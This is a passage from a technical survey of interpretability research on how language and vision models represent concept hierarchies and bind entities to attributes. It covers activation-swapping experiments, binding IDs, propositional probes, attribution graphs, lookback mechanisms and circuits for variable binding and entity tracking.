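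$$\min\left(d_c^* \cdot d_c,\; d_c^* \cdot d_p\right).$$

Training encourages a high score because the top level has to reconstruct the activation by itself, and each further level has to improve that reconstruction. By this standard, Tree SAE found substantially more parent-child pairs than the other SAEs compared.

Both conditions suit relations between kinds, but not between parts and wholes. Every dog is an animal, and the direction for "dog" may well be the direction for "animal" plus something more specific. But a wheel may belong to a bicycle, and a car's wheels may be hidden, so neither "car" nor "wheel" reliably implies the other. There is also no reason for the direction for "car" to point towards the one for "wheel". Cao and colleagues trained their main dictionaries on GPT-2's activations for text and did not test for parts. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder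 Architectures* (2025) also builds in kinds, with a parent latent for a category and a small space of child latents for its possible values.

Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) tested six sparse autoencoder designs on visual data in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?* They treated both kind-of and part-of relations as links between a general concept and a more specific one, so "tennis racket" comes under "tennis". For most designs, they linked two latents if one was usually active whenever the other was. One tree put roosters, hens and eggs under "chicken", although an egg is neither a kind of chicken nor part of one. Another put swimming pools and billiard tables under "pool", probably because CLIP learned from captions.

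The experiments on CLIP and DINOv2 used one vector per picture, so a link between "racket" and "tennis" may mean only that the two occur in the same pictures. Most of the hierarchies had just two levels. In the design with built-in categories, child latents were rarely more specific than their parents. Some of the methods recover categories, with mixed success, but none of these studies shows that a dictionary can assign parts to individual objects. Meta-SAEs don't show this either, because they split a latent's direction into components of its meaning.

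### Latents active away from their cause

Latents for "red" and "wheel" can be active in the same patch even if the wheel is not red. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) show why in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*. Attention moves information between patches, so a latent may be active far from whatever caused it. In their SAEs for CLIP, a latent they call "Despair" was most active in a patch of background floor. They traced its activation to spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The latent required both the pills and a frowning face.

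Han and colleagues checked their tracing method by starting with a blank image and restoring patches of the original one at a time. Latents recovered faster when they first restored the patches that the tracing had ranked highest, rather than those where the latent had been most active. They also inspected the first 100 latents in each layer by hand. Latents active away from the patches that caused their activity were rare before layer 9 but made up about 14 per cent at layer 22. Two latents that share a patch in late layers may therefore represent different objects.

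The tracing can also correct a label that names only one part. One latent seemed to respond to open mouths, but it also needed eyes and a nose, so Han and colleagues describe it as a "roaring face". Their test restores each patch to its original place, so it can show which parts the latent needs but not whether they must belong to the same face.

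## Interventions that show how language models tag and retrieve bound pairs

Showing that a model uses a pairing takes an intervention, because a probe can show only that an activation contains it. In *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) changed which country (the "attribute") a model assigned to a person (the "entity") without changing the text. Their texts had sentences such as "Alice lives in the capital city of France" followed by one about Bob and Thailand, and the model had to name the city where one of them lives. They chose the pairings at random, so the model could not have learned them in training and had to hold them in its activations.

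### Swapping activations between texts

Feng and Steinhardt ran the language model LLaMA-30B on two texts with different people and countries. At every layer, they replaced the activations at the first country in one text with those at the first country in the other. Suppose the first text is about Alice and Bob, and the second begins with Carol, who lives in the capital of Italy. After the replacement, the model answers that Alice lives in Rome, and its answer about Bob stays the same. If the researchers also replace the activations at "Alice" with those at "Carol", the model places Carol in Rome and has no clear preference when asked about Alice. The activations at all other tokens in the text stayed fixed, so the replacements couldn't change how the model had processed them.

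If the activation at "Italy" had recorded that the country was Carol's, a question about Alice would not have led the model to it. Yet something must connect it to Alice, although it came from a text that never mentioned her. One candidate is its place in the text. In LLaMA, attention heads apply information about token positions separately in each layer, so researchers can change the position that an activation appears to have. When Feng and Steinhardt exchanged the apparent positions of the two people or the two countries, the answers hardly changed. (Countries in later positions became slightly more likely answers, whichever person the question was about.)

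Feng and Steinhardt conclude that the activations of paired items contain a matching tag, which they call a binding ID. The first person and first country in the text share one tag, and the second person and second country share another.

### Moving the tags

The simplest way to attach a tag is to add it. For pair number $k$, with entity $e$ and attribute $a$, Feng and Steinhardt proposed

$$Z_{E_k} = f_E(e) + b_E(k), \qquad Z_{A_k} = f_A(a) + b_A(k),$$

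where $f$ is the content and $b$ is the tag. They could not observe a tag by itself, but they could estimate the difference between two tags. Averaged over many texts with random names, the contents at the first and second name should be about the same, which leaves

$$\Delta_E = \overline{Z_{E_1}} - \overline{Z_{E_0}} \approx b_E(1) - b_E(0).$$

The pair numbers start at 0, so $\Delta_E$ is the second tag minus the first. Adding it to the first name's representation and subtracting it from the second's swaps their tags. Feng and Steinhardt estimated the differences from 500 texts and measured how often the model still answered according to the original text.

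| Change | Correct about first person (%) | Correct about second person (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 100 |
| Exchange the countries' tags | 0 | 3 |
| Exchange the people's tags | 0 | 1 |
| Exchange both | 97 | 99 |
| Add random vectors of the same length | 97–98 | 100 |

Exchanging only one set of tags effectively turns a text into the other member of its swap pair, with all four contents unchanged. Exchanging both sets is the most informative test. The second edit undid the first, because the tags matched again. If the edits had merely damaged the activations, two of them should have done more harm than one.

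The model can also reason with the altered pairings. In a harder task, LLaMA-65B had to work out a person's favourite colour from the city where they lived. Swapping one set of tags lowered accuracy from 73–79 per cent to 24–28 per cent, and swapping both restored it to 71–77 per cent.

### What a tag represents

If a tag means "first pair" rather than "red" or "lives in France", it should also work in texts about other subjects. Feng and Steinhardt tested this on texts with three people and three countries. They removed the differences between the tags, which reduced accuracy to about chance (33 per cent), and then added differences estimated from various kinds of text. Accuracy was 88 per cent with differences from the same kind of text, 80 per cent with those from texts about food, 71 per cent with those from texts about coloured shapes, and 31 per cent with random vectors. Because a vector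 estimated from sentences about coloured shapes can help the model connect people with countries, it cannot stand for a colour or for the relation of living somewhere.

The same tags recur across texts, at least when the texts are short and uniform, so a sparse autoencoder could in principle learn a latent for "first pair". If the model invented new tags for each text, a possibility that Wattenberg and Viégas raised, averaging over 500 texts would have cancelled them out.

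Feng and Steinhardt found binding IDs in all the sufficiently large models they tested from two families, but not in every task. One exception was a multiple-choice task that listed the options first, for instance "C: Negative" and "A: Positive", and then gave a film review. They compared this text with a version that swapped the letters. Copying the activations at the end of the option words from one text to the other was almost enough to change the letter that the model chose, even though those words were the same in both texts. Copying an activation that contained only "negative" and "first pair" would have made no difference. The model had evidently combined each option with its letter in a conjunctive representation, rather than linking them with a shared tag.

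Training data may influence which kind of code a network learns. In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks to continue patterns of the form ABA or ABB with arbitrary tokens. They computed the average activation at the third token for each pattern and swapped the two averages. When any token could play either role in training, the swap changed the answer to the other pattern 98 per cent of the time. When each token always played the same role, the swap almost never changed the answer, even though the network was nearly perfect on new examples of the same kind. Li and Webb report that the diversity of the data also determined whether binding IDs emerged in a separate task with entities and attributes, and that even networks without attention showed signs of them. High accuracy alone is therefore not evidence of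 abstract tags, because a network can rely on fixed associations when its training data allow it.

### Order as a direction

In *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) describe more exactly what such a tag may contain. Each of their texts listed seven objects in seven boxes (for example, "The coffee is in Box Z, the stone is in Box M ...") and ended with a question about what one box contained. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the activations at the box's name in the question. In the middle layers of Llama2-7B, the boxes lay along the main direction in the order they were listed.

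Dai and colleagues then moved the activation for Box Z along this direction in equal steps. The objects in the list were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. Over six steps, the model output "stone", "map", "map" again, "string", "watch" and "meat". It skipped "coat" because each place in the list covers a range of values along the direction, and equal steps don't always land in successive ranges.

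The direction encodes the order of the boxes, not the number of tokens before each one. Adding words at the start of a text moves every box later without changing the order, and the length of the added text had almost no correlation with the activations' values along the direction. This agrees with Feng and Steinhardt's finding that token positions hardly matter.

However, matching order doesn't prove that the model has bound an object to a box. Dai and colleagues rewrote the texts to mention the same objects and boxes without relating them, for example by describing a bell and Box F as "scattered around". The order of the objects along the direction still matched the order of the boxes almost as closely as before. A monitor that took matching order as proof of a relation might therefore report that the bell was in Box F. The study also covers only activations in the question, so its results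 don't show how a model works out the order while reading the list.

### Reading out whole propositions

To read bound pairs from tags, one needs to know which entity tag matches which attribute tag. Feng and Steinhardt's averages don't provide this, because they compare people only with people and countries only with countries. Feng and colleagues get this information for their propositional probes by measuring which pairs of directions the model treats as matching.

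They took texts with two people and two countries and moved each set of tags to its midpoint, so that the model had to guess. Next they added a vector $x$ to the first person's activation and $y$ to the first country's, and subtracted the same vectors from the second pair. Let $F(x,y)$ be the average probability of a correct answer. It starts at 1/2 and rises if $x$ and $y$ act as matching tags. For small changes,

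$$F(x,y) \approx \tfrac{1}{2} + x^THy,$$

where $H$ is a matrix that one can calculate from the second derivatives of $F$. Feng and colleagues kept its 50 strongest directions, out of 5,120 dimensions, and call them the binding subspace. With these directions as the columns of $U$ and their strengths on the diagonal of $S$, the similarity of two tokens $s$ and $t$ is

$$d(s,t) = Z_s^T\,U S^2 U^T Z_t.$$

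Separate linear probes detect names, countries, foods and occupations in the activations of Tulu-2-13B, a version of Llama 2 trained to follow instructions. The method then assigns each country, food or occupation to the name with the highest similarity.

The researchers fitted the probes to simple sentences about two people, with six facts in each text, and tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also made the model answer wrongly, either by starting the text with "Always answer the opposite" or by training it to give wrong answers about Spanish texts. In the table, "overlap" is the number of correct propositions divided by the number of distinct propositions that appear in the text, the readout or both.

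| Text | Model's answers: overlap | Model's answers: all six correct (%) | Probes: overlap | Probes: all six correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sentences | 1.00 | 100 | 0.99 | 97 |
| Stories | 0.98 | 93 | 0.90 | 55 |
| Spanish stories | 0.78 | 40 | 0.78 | 26 |
| Stories, told to answer the opposite | 0.48 | 4 | 0.90 | 55 |
| Spanish stories, trained to answer wrongly | 0.00 | 0 | 0.68 | 9 |

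Instructing the model to answer the opposite had no visible effect on the probes. Training it to answer wrongly did affect them, but they still recovered most of the facts. The binding subspace was essential. When Feng and colleagues replaced it with a random one, the overlap on simple sentences fell to 0.33, equivalent to getting three of the six facts right (3 shared propositions out of 9 distinct ones).

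The probes did less well in tests of gender bias, where a text stated the genders of people in two occupations. They were less biased towards stereotypes than the model's answers, but still biased. Feng and colleagues infer that the bias acts partly when the model forms the pairing and partly when it answers. A monitor that reads the pairing can correct only the bias that acts when the model answers.

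The subspace also mixes relations with order. In one test, the text introduced Alice and Bob, then gave the country of "the latter" before that of "the former". The probes got both countries right 44 per cent of the time. Random assignment would give 25 per cent, and matching by order alone would give zero. Requiring a different country for each person raised the figure to 76 per cent. With three people, the similarity measure no longer clearly distinguished the second from the third.

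The method builds in the relation by treating every country as a place where someone lives. If a text said that Greg hated Peru, the readout might well include LivesIn(Greg, Peru). *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues more broadly that such probes are far from open-ended and cannot yield propositions that nobody anticipated.

### Three ways to retrieve an answer

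In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) examined texts with up to 20 groups of entities, rather than just two or three pairs, and found that order alone no longer explained how models retrieve bound entities. They distinguish three mechanisms a model could use to answer a question such as "What does Tim love?"

The positional mechanism uses the order of the groups. Tim is in the fourth clause, so the model retrieves that clause's object. The lexical mechanism uses the name and retrieves the object from the clause that contains "Tim". The reflexive mechanism uses a direct pointer to the answer.

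This last mechanism is useful for questions such as "Who loves tea?" Tokens in these models cannot attend to later tokens, so in "Tim loves tea" the activation at "Tim" cannot contain any information about tea, and the model cannot find Tim by searching for a name marked "tea". But the activation at "tea" can pick up a pointer to Tim. When "tea" appears again in the question, the model can retrieve this pointer and follow it back to the name.

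In ordinary use, all three mechanisms give the same answer. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues built pairs of texts for which the mechanisms would give different answers. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea. The question is what Tim loves, and the correct answer is "tea". In the counterfactual text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea. The question is what Ann loves, and the correct answer is "pie".

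The researchers ran the model on the counterfactual, took the activation at the last token of the question, and inserted it into the run on the original text. They chose the last layer before the model retrieves its answer, so the activation should contain the information the model uses to find the answer but not the answer itself. The model's output after the swap depends on what that information is.

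| What the model uses | What the patch brings in | Answer from the original text |
|---|---|---|
| Position | "Second clause", where Ann was | Jam |
| Name | "Ann" | Ale |
| Pointer to the answer | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None of these | Nothing relevant | Tea |

The answer "pie" is ambiguous, because the patch might have copied the finished answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore changed the counterfactual so that Ann loved cod, which the original text doesn't mention. A copied answer would still produce "cod", but a pointer to "cod" would have no matching word to retrieve. In tests of this kind on Gemma-2-2B, patching the chosen layer did not make the model give the missing word, but patching the next layer did, by which point the model had retrieved the answer. The model can therefore give an answer that is absent from the text, so the earlier activation must contain a pointer.

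### Twenty groups

With 20 groups, position alone determined the model's answer when it pointed to the first or last group. For groups in the middle, position explained only about 20 per cent of the model's behaviour. Many of the other answers came from groups near the one that position indicated, so the model seemed to represent position only roughly.

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise, and which one mattered more depended on the position of the item being retrieved. In a group such as "John put the medicine in the office", the model relied mainly on the pointer to retrieve the first item, mainly on the other words in the question to retrieve the last, and on both to retrieve the middle one. This pattern held in nine models from three families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

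Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the mechanisms in one formula. Suppose that position points to group $i_P$, the words in the question to group $i_L$, and the pointer to group $i_R$. The score for the answer in group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}.$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on $i_P$. Its width is a quadratic function of the place in the list,

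$$\sigma(i_P) = \alpha\Big(\frac{i_P}{n}\Big)^2 + \beta\,\frac{i_P}{n} + \gamma,$$

with $n$ groups in total, which allows it to be wider in the middle. The other two terms each add a fixed amount to a single group. In the example with Ann and Tim, $i_P = 2$, $i_L = 1$ and $i_R = 3$. "Jam" gets the peak of the curve, "ale" gets a value from the side of the curve plus $w_{\text{lex}}[1]$, "pie" gets a value from the other side plus $w_{\text{ref}}[3]$, and "tea" gets only what remains of the curve two places from its centre. A softmax, which makes the scores positive and scales them to add up to 1, turns them into probabilities.

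The researchers fitted the weights and the three width parameters to patching results from Gemma-2-2B, then tested the formula on held-out combinations of $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$. They scored the similarity between the formula's predictions and the model's probabilities from 0 to 1, where 1 means identical.

| Formula | Similarity |
|---|---|
| All three mechanisms | 0.95 |
| All three, with an exact position | 0.85 |
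| Blurred position alone | 0.69–0.84 |
| Equal probability for every group | 0.50 |
| Exact position alone | 0.44 |

The contrast between 0.95 and 0.44 understates how much position contributes. The 0.44 score for position alone, which is worse than guessing uniformly, depends on assuming that the model identifies a single group with certainty. When the position is blurred, position alone scores much higher, though still clearly below the full formula.

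The 0.95 also describes probabilities averaged over 150 patches for each combination of the three indices, so the formula predicts typical behaviour rather than each individual answer. The patches make the mechanisms conflict, which normal text doesn't do. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues made position point to the same answer as the mechanism that was strongest for the question, the model consistently gave that answer.

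Position becomes unreliable mainly because of the number of groups, not the length of the text. The researchers found this by padding texts with fewer groups until they were as long as those with 20. But with about 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the lexical mechanism weakened, and almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list apart from the first group. This may help explain why language models often fail to use information in the middle of long texts.

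*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) supports part of this account with a different method. It finds that the vectors attention heads compare contain separate subspaces for order and for the identity of the word in the question.

### What an intervention needs in advance

In a text with two pairs, every pair is either first or last, where retrieval by position works best. Feng and Steinhardt's swaps gave evidence against a lexical mechanism in such texts, since the model could link Alice to a country whose activation came from a text without her. That conclusion was sound for the texts they used, but it doesn't extend to texts with 20 groups, and testing more two-pair texts would not have revealed this.

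Feng and Steinhardt had earlier found that a model confuses tags that lie close together. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues trained probes to identify a group's place in the list from its activations, the middle groups overlapped, and more so as the list grew. Tags for order may become too crowded to distinguish.

To estimate a tag in each of these experiments, researchers also had to decide which tokens formed a pair and assume that the model adds tags to content. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* (2026), which also estimates tags from averages, acknowledges that such interventions may underestimate a mechanism if the binding information is nonlinear, spread over several subspaces or transformed from layer to layer. An edit may therefore fail even when the model has a binding code, because the researchers assumed the wrong one.

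An edit can change a model's answer without changing the binding, so it has to be tested on matched inputs. Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, used pairs of sentences such as ones in which a doctor either treated someone or received treatment. They worked in a small subspace of the residual stream whose directions correspond to words the model might produce, and pushed activations along a direction for the doctor's role. A push that merely favours the answer "doctor" does so equally in both kinds of sentence, whereas one that changes the role should narrow the difference between them. In two of the three models, the push changed the answers but affected this difference no more than control pushes of the same strength did. With only one kind of sentence, the researchers could have mistaken the changed answers for a new binding.

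Matched inputs can also reveal that a hypothesis is incomplete. In the experiment with Ann and Tim, each mechanism predicts a particular word, so any other answer is a sign that something is missing. Gur-Arieh and colleagues counted these other answers separately and found that they clustered around the expected position. This led to the blurred curve, but the researchers had to work out that explanation themselves. These texts would not reveal a fourth mechanism that always gave the same answer as one of the first three.

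## Circuit analyses of binding in language models

Swapping binding IDs changes which country a language model assigns to a person, but it doesn't show which components write the IDs, compare them and retrieve the answer. Circuit analyses look for those components. Many of them are attention heads, because an attention head compares information at two different tokens.

### How attention matches two tokens

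*Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) gives a typical test of binding. The model is given the text "The medicine is in box D, the rose is in box C" and has to continue "Box D contains the". It must find "medicine" from the last token.

An attention head forms its query by multiplying the vector at the current token, $x_i$, by a matrix $W_Q$, and its keys by multiplying the vector at each earlier token, $x_j$, by a matrix $W_K$. The score for an earlier token is the inner product of query and key:

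$$s_{ij} = (W_Qx_i)^T(W_Kx_j) = x_i^T W_{QK}\,x_j.$$

A softmax turns these scores into the weights $A_{ij}$ with which the head copies information from each token.

Suppose "medicine" carries the tag $t_1$ and "rose" carries the tag $t_2$, where the tags are perpendicular unit vectors. The last token carries the tag of the box in the question. If $W_{QK}$ compares only the tags, a question about box D gives "medicine" a score of 1 and "rose" a score of 0. A question about box C reverses the scores, although the vectors at "medicine" and "rose" are unchanged. The answer therefore depends on which word's tag matches the last token's tag, not on a latent at either word.

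### Attribution graphs and the attention gap

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), from the AI company Anthropic, introduced a widely discussed way to draw circuits. The method replaces a model's MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the SAE that predicts the MLPs' outputs from a small number of active latents. It then draws an attribution graph for one prompt at a time. The graph's nodes are mainly latents and words, and its edges show how strongly one node contributes to another.

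To make these contributions add up, they run the model once and hold its attention weights at the values from that run. If latent $s$ is active at token $j$ with strength $a_s$, its contribution to latent $t$ at token $i$ through one layer of attention is

$$a_s \sum_h A^h_{ij}\; e_t^T W^h_{OV}\, d_s.$$

The sum is over the attention heads $h$. The vector $d_s$ is the direction that latent $s$ writes, $e_t$ is the direction that latent $t$ responds to, and $W^h_{OV}$ determines what the head copies. In the box example, the binding affects only $A^h_{ij}$, which the graph treats as given. The graph would contain an edge from "medicine" to the answer, but it would not explain why the model attended to "medicine" rather than "rose".

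Ameisen and colleagues met this problem with the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally", but not that the model attended to that word because "Aunt" preceded it. For a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traces the answer "B" to option B, but doesn't show how the model chose that option. Ameisen and colleagues suggest that binding IDs may help link the letter to the year. They call their graphs "essentially useless" for many prompts of this kind.

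### Splitting attention scores into pairs of latents

Four months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, filled part of this gap. They trained SAEs on the residual stream, so that each token's vector became a sum of latents plus an error. If latent $a$ has strength $z_a$ at the current token and latent $b$ has strength $z'_b$ at the earlier one, the attention score is

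$$s_{ij} = \sum_{a,b} z_a z'_b\; d_a^T W_{QK}\, d_b + \text{terms for biases and errors}.$$

Each term in the sum belongs to a pair of latents, one on the query side and one on the key side. With a hundred latents active at each token, one head has 10,000 such terms for each pair of tokens, so the researchers rank the terms by size and read the largest. They also calculate how much each head contributes to an edge of the graph to decide which heads to examine.

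For the prompt about Aunt Sally, this recovered both halves of the mechanism. One set of heads copied "Aunt" to the token "Sally" by matching a latent for first names with a latent for titles. At the second "Aunt", other heads attended to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Removing the "name of an aunt or uncle" latent from the keys of these heads made the model predict common names for aunts instead of "Sally".

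In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", the score at the second "Mary" had at least two separate sources. "Mary" matched "token after Mary", and "name of an aunt or uncle" matched itself, while the mixed pairs contributed little. But neither prompt mentions a second relative. If the text had also introduced an Uncle Bob, a latent that covers both aunts and uncles could not have distinguished the two names.

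The method also found heads that check whether a property fits an object. When asked whether a banana is yellow, the model used "concordance heads", whose scores rise when the colour and the noun go together, and "discordance heads", whose scores rise when they don't. Weakening a "yellow" latent and strengthening a "red" one on the query side changed the answer from yes to no. The same heads distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. These heads compare pairs of features with what the model learned in training, whereas binding in a text requires pairings that the model has never seen.

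Kamath and colleagues list entity binding as a future application of their method, but the method may have trouble with it because it can label only what the SAE captures. If the SAE leaves binding tags in its reconstruction error, as the algebra of tags suggests it might, the match between tags will appear among the unlabeled error terms. The method also explains the score for one token at a time and does not automatically identify the competing tokens that scored lower.

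### Lookbacks

Patching requires a hypothesis about the algorithm, but not a dictionary. In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) tested such a hypothesis on short stories about two characters. In a typical story, Bob fills one container with beer and Carla fills another with coffee, and neither sees what the other does. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that character couldn't know.

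They found that Llama-3-70B-Instruct repeatedly uses what they call a lookback. The model copies a tag to two places. One copy, the address, sits at an earlier token beside some useful information, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, goes to a later token. When the pointer matches the address, an attention head brings the payload forward. To answer a question about Carla's container, the model uses two lookbacks in a row:

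1. In layers 20 to 34, the tokens for the characters and containers hold tags for their order in the story, such as "second character" and "second container".
2. By layers 33 to 38, the token for each drink holds copies of its character's and container's tags as an address. Its payload is a third tag for the drink's own place in the order.
3. The last token receives the tags of the character and container in the question. They match the address at "coffee", and the last token retrieves the tag "second drink", which it holds from layer 34 to layer 52.
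4. This tag now acts as a pointer itself. Between layers 52 and 56, the model uses it to retrieve the word "coffee".

To test the last two steps, the researchers ran the model on a second story with the characters and containers in the opposite order and new drinks, so that the right answer was "tea", the first drink. They then copied the activation at the second story's last token into the original run. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which was not the right answer to either story. The activation at those layers therefore contained "first drink", which in the original story is beer.

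In another experiment, the researchers swapped the tags at the characters and containers. The answer changed only if they also held the activations at the drinks fixed. Otherwise the new tags spread to both the address and the pointer, so the two still matched, much as Feng and Steinhardt's two swaps cancelled each other.

If the story adds that Bob can see Carla's actions, the model uses a further lookback. The researchers patched in activations from a version of the story in which one character could see the other. Patching at the sentence about visibility worked between layers 10 and 23, and patching at the question and answer worked after layer 31. In between, neither patch worked alone but both together did, so an experiment that patched one site at a time would have found no effect at those layers. The pointer was already in one place and the address in another, so changing just one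 broke the match.

Prakash and colleagues report the same mechanism in two other models and on a second set of stories. They tested only stories that the model answered correctly, so the circuit doesn't explain the model's mistakes.

### Variables in programs

A lookback finds one item, but some questions require a chain of lookbacks. In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) trained a small transformer on 17-line programs with chains of up to four steps. A program might contain the lines `b = 8`, `q = b` and `z = q` among irrelevant ones, and end with a query for the value of `z`.

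The network learned the task in three phases. At first it guessed digits and was right about 12 per cent of the time. It then learned to answer with the number on the first or second line, which raised its accuracy to 56 per cent because long chains often start there. Much later, its accuracy climbed to over 99.9 per cent.

To find out how the trained network follows a chain, Wu and colleagues changed the number at the start of the chain and patched the resulting activations into the original run. A few heads in layers 6 to 9 moved the number along the chain from line to line, and three heads in layer 11 then passed it to the final token. One head in layer 8 took part in both the second and third steps, which suggests that the network reuses the same code along the chain. The researchers also identified a 10-dimensional subspace for numbers and a 26-dimensional one for variable names. Swapping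 only the contents of these subspaces between programs produced the expected answer 92 and 87 per cent of the time, respectively.

The network still used the older shortcut when the answer was on the first line and the chain had two or more steps, moving the number almost directly to the end in an early layer. It followed the chain only when the shortcut would have failed. A researcher who had studied only programs with the answer on line 1 would have described the wrong circuit for most of the others, and the network's near-perfect accuracy would not have revealed the mistake. The account is also incomplete, because in chains of four steps patching could not trace the number past the second step, even though the network still answered correctly.

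### When the contents of a box change

In stories and programs like these, a pairing never changes once it has been stated. *A retrieval conditioned rebinding circuit for dynamic entity tracking* studies pairings that do change. Its texts put a rabbit in Box R, a sock in Box S and a toy in Box T, then tell the model to swap the contents of R and S and ask what Box R contains. The model could rewrite its record of all the boxes as soon as it reads about the swap, or it could keep the original record and look up S when asked about R.

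The evidence favours the second account. Information about the sock reached the answer directly from its first mention in the text, without passing through an updated Box R. Patching the full stop after the swap mainly affected the answer about one box, while patching the last token before the answer affected all three.

The researchers then searched for the attention heads responsible. They tested the circuit by replacing the outputs of all other heads with averages, and counted a prediction as correct if the model ranked the right object above the other two.

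| Model | Heads in circuit | Circuit alone (%) | Whole model (%) | Random heads (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 38 of 672 | 89 | 100 | 34 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 of 768 | 91 | 100 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 42 of 672 | 71 | 71 | 34 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 of 1,024 | 84 | 99 | 38 |

In Gemma-2-9B, one group of attention heads selects which object to read. Moving the tag in these heads' queries from the correct pair to another pair shifted the ratio of attention between the two by a factor of about 14 towards the other pair. Moving the tags in the keys shifted it by a factor of 8. Doing both returned the ratio almost to its original value, as expected if the heads compare tags.

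The evidence for such a comparison is much weaker in other models. In Gemma-3-12B, moving the tag in the query shifted the ratio by a factor of only 1.3. In the Llama models, changing the queries had either little effect or not the predicted one, and the effects of changing both sides did not cancel out. The final circuit for Gemma-2-9B contains none of the heads that were supposed to supply the original pairing of box and object, so it explains how the model reads the pairing better than it explains how the model forms the pairing.

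Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, tested language models with seven boxes and instructions to put in, remove or move objects. They trained linear probes on the last token before the answer in CodeLlama-13B. Probes for whether an object was in the box being asked about were right nearly 90 per cent of the time (chance is about 50). Probes for which box each object was in stayed below 30 per cent (chance is about 12). Probes also failed to find the box's earlier contents in earlier layers, where they should appear if the model worked through the instructions in order. The low scores don't rule out an encoding that linear probes miss, but they are consistent with the rebinding study. These models seem to gather what they need about one box when asked about it, rather than keep an up-to-date record of all the boxes.

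The model processes instructions to add an object with a circuit much like the one it uses for the initial description. For removal, it takes a shortcut by marking the object as removed, and the mark that affects the answer does not specify the box. Erasing this mark at the object's own token restored the object to the model's answer. Probes could also detect at the box's token which object had left which box, but erasing that information did not restore the object.

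A removal mark that doesn't specify a box should cause binding errors, and Tang and colleagues designed texts to provoke them. In some of these texts, two boxes each contain a pill, and the pill is then removed from one of them. CodeLlama-13B also omitted the pill from the other box in 56 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 27 per cent. Erasing the mark corrected about three-quarters of these errors in both models. The rates were higher (84 and 49 per cent) when the text removed a hat from a box that didn't contain it while the hat was in another box, but the right answer is less clear there because the instruction makes no sense. The shortcut didn't show up in the standard test because that test never puts the same kind of object in two boxes.

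### Symbols for roles

In all these tasks, the text states which items belong together, but sometimes a model has to infer an item's role from a pattern. Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern, either ABA or ABB, made of random tokens. The model completed a third example correctly 95 per cent of the time.

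The proposed circuit has three stages. In early layers, symbol abstraction heads compare the third token of each example with the two before it. In "cat dog cat", the third token matches the first, so the head attends there. It copies the position "first" rather than the word "cat", and the third token then carries a code for the role A. In "dog cat cat", the third token matches the second, so the same word gets the role B. In the middle layers, symbolic induction heads use these roles to predict whether the next token should have role A or B. Retrieval heads in later layers then find the word that has this role in the unfinished example.

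The patching test separates roles from words. For example, "cat dog cat, sun tree" and "dog cat cat, tree sun" should both continue with "sun", the first because it follows the pattern ABA and the second because it follows ABB. If a patch from the second text transfers only the role B into the first, the answer should become "tree", which neither text would produce alone. Patches at the expected heads pushed the model towards this answer. Disabling the most important heads of any of the three kinds quickly reduced the probability of the correct answer to zero, whereas disabling the least important heads in the same layers did so only when almost none were left.

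The roles are not perfectly abstract. The outputs of the first two kinds of head were most similar when the roles matched, but also somewhat similar when the words matched. Yang and colleagues suggest that this word-specific information might help explain why language models reason better about some subjects than others.

### How varied data produces symbols

Llama's training data are too large and mixed to show where such codes come from, so Li and Webb trained small networks on the same patterns. They then swapped average activations between patterns. The swap almost never worked when each token had a fixed role in training, and its success also depended on other kinds of variety.

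| What varied | Least varied | Success of swap (%) | More varied | Success of swap (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 200 | Near 0 | 100,000 | 100 |
| Vocabulary | 50 tokens | 0 | 500 tokens | Near 100 |
| Patterns, with 100 tokens | 2 | 5 | 10 | 95 |

The first row is the least informative, because networks trained on few examples had not learned the task well enough to solve new cases. Networks with 100 tokens and two patterns did solve new cases, but the swap still rarely worked. It worked far more often after much more training, so these networks first learned a statistical shortcut and only later a more abstract solution.

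The researchers trained networks with every token in a fixed role, then reversed those roles in the test. Networks with a 100-token vocabulary failed, but those with larger vocabularies passed. The second result is hard to reconcile with the swap's low success rate under fixed roles, unless the two experiments used different vocabularies or the networks that passed used an abstract code that the swap didn't affect.

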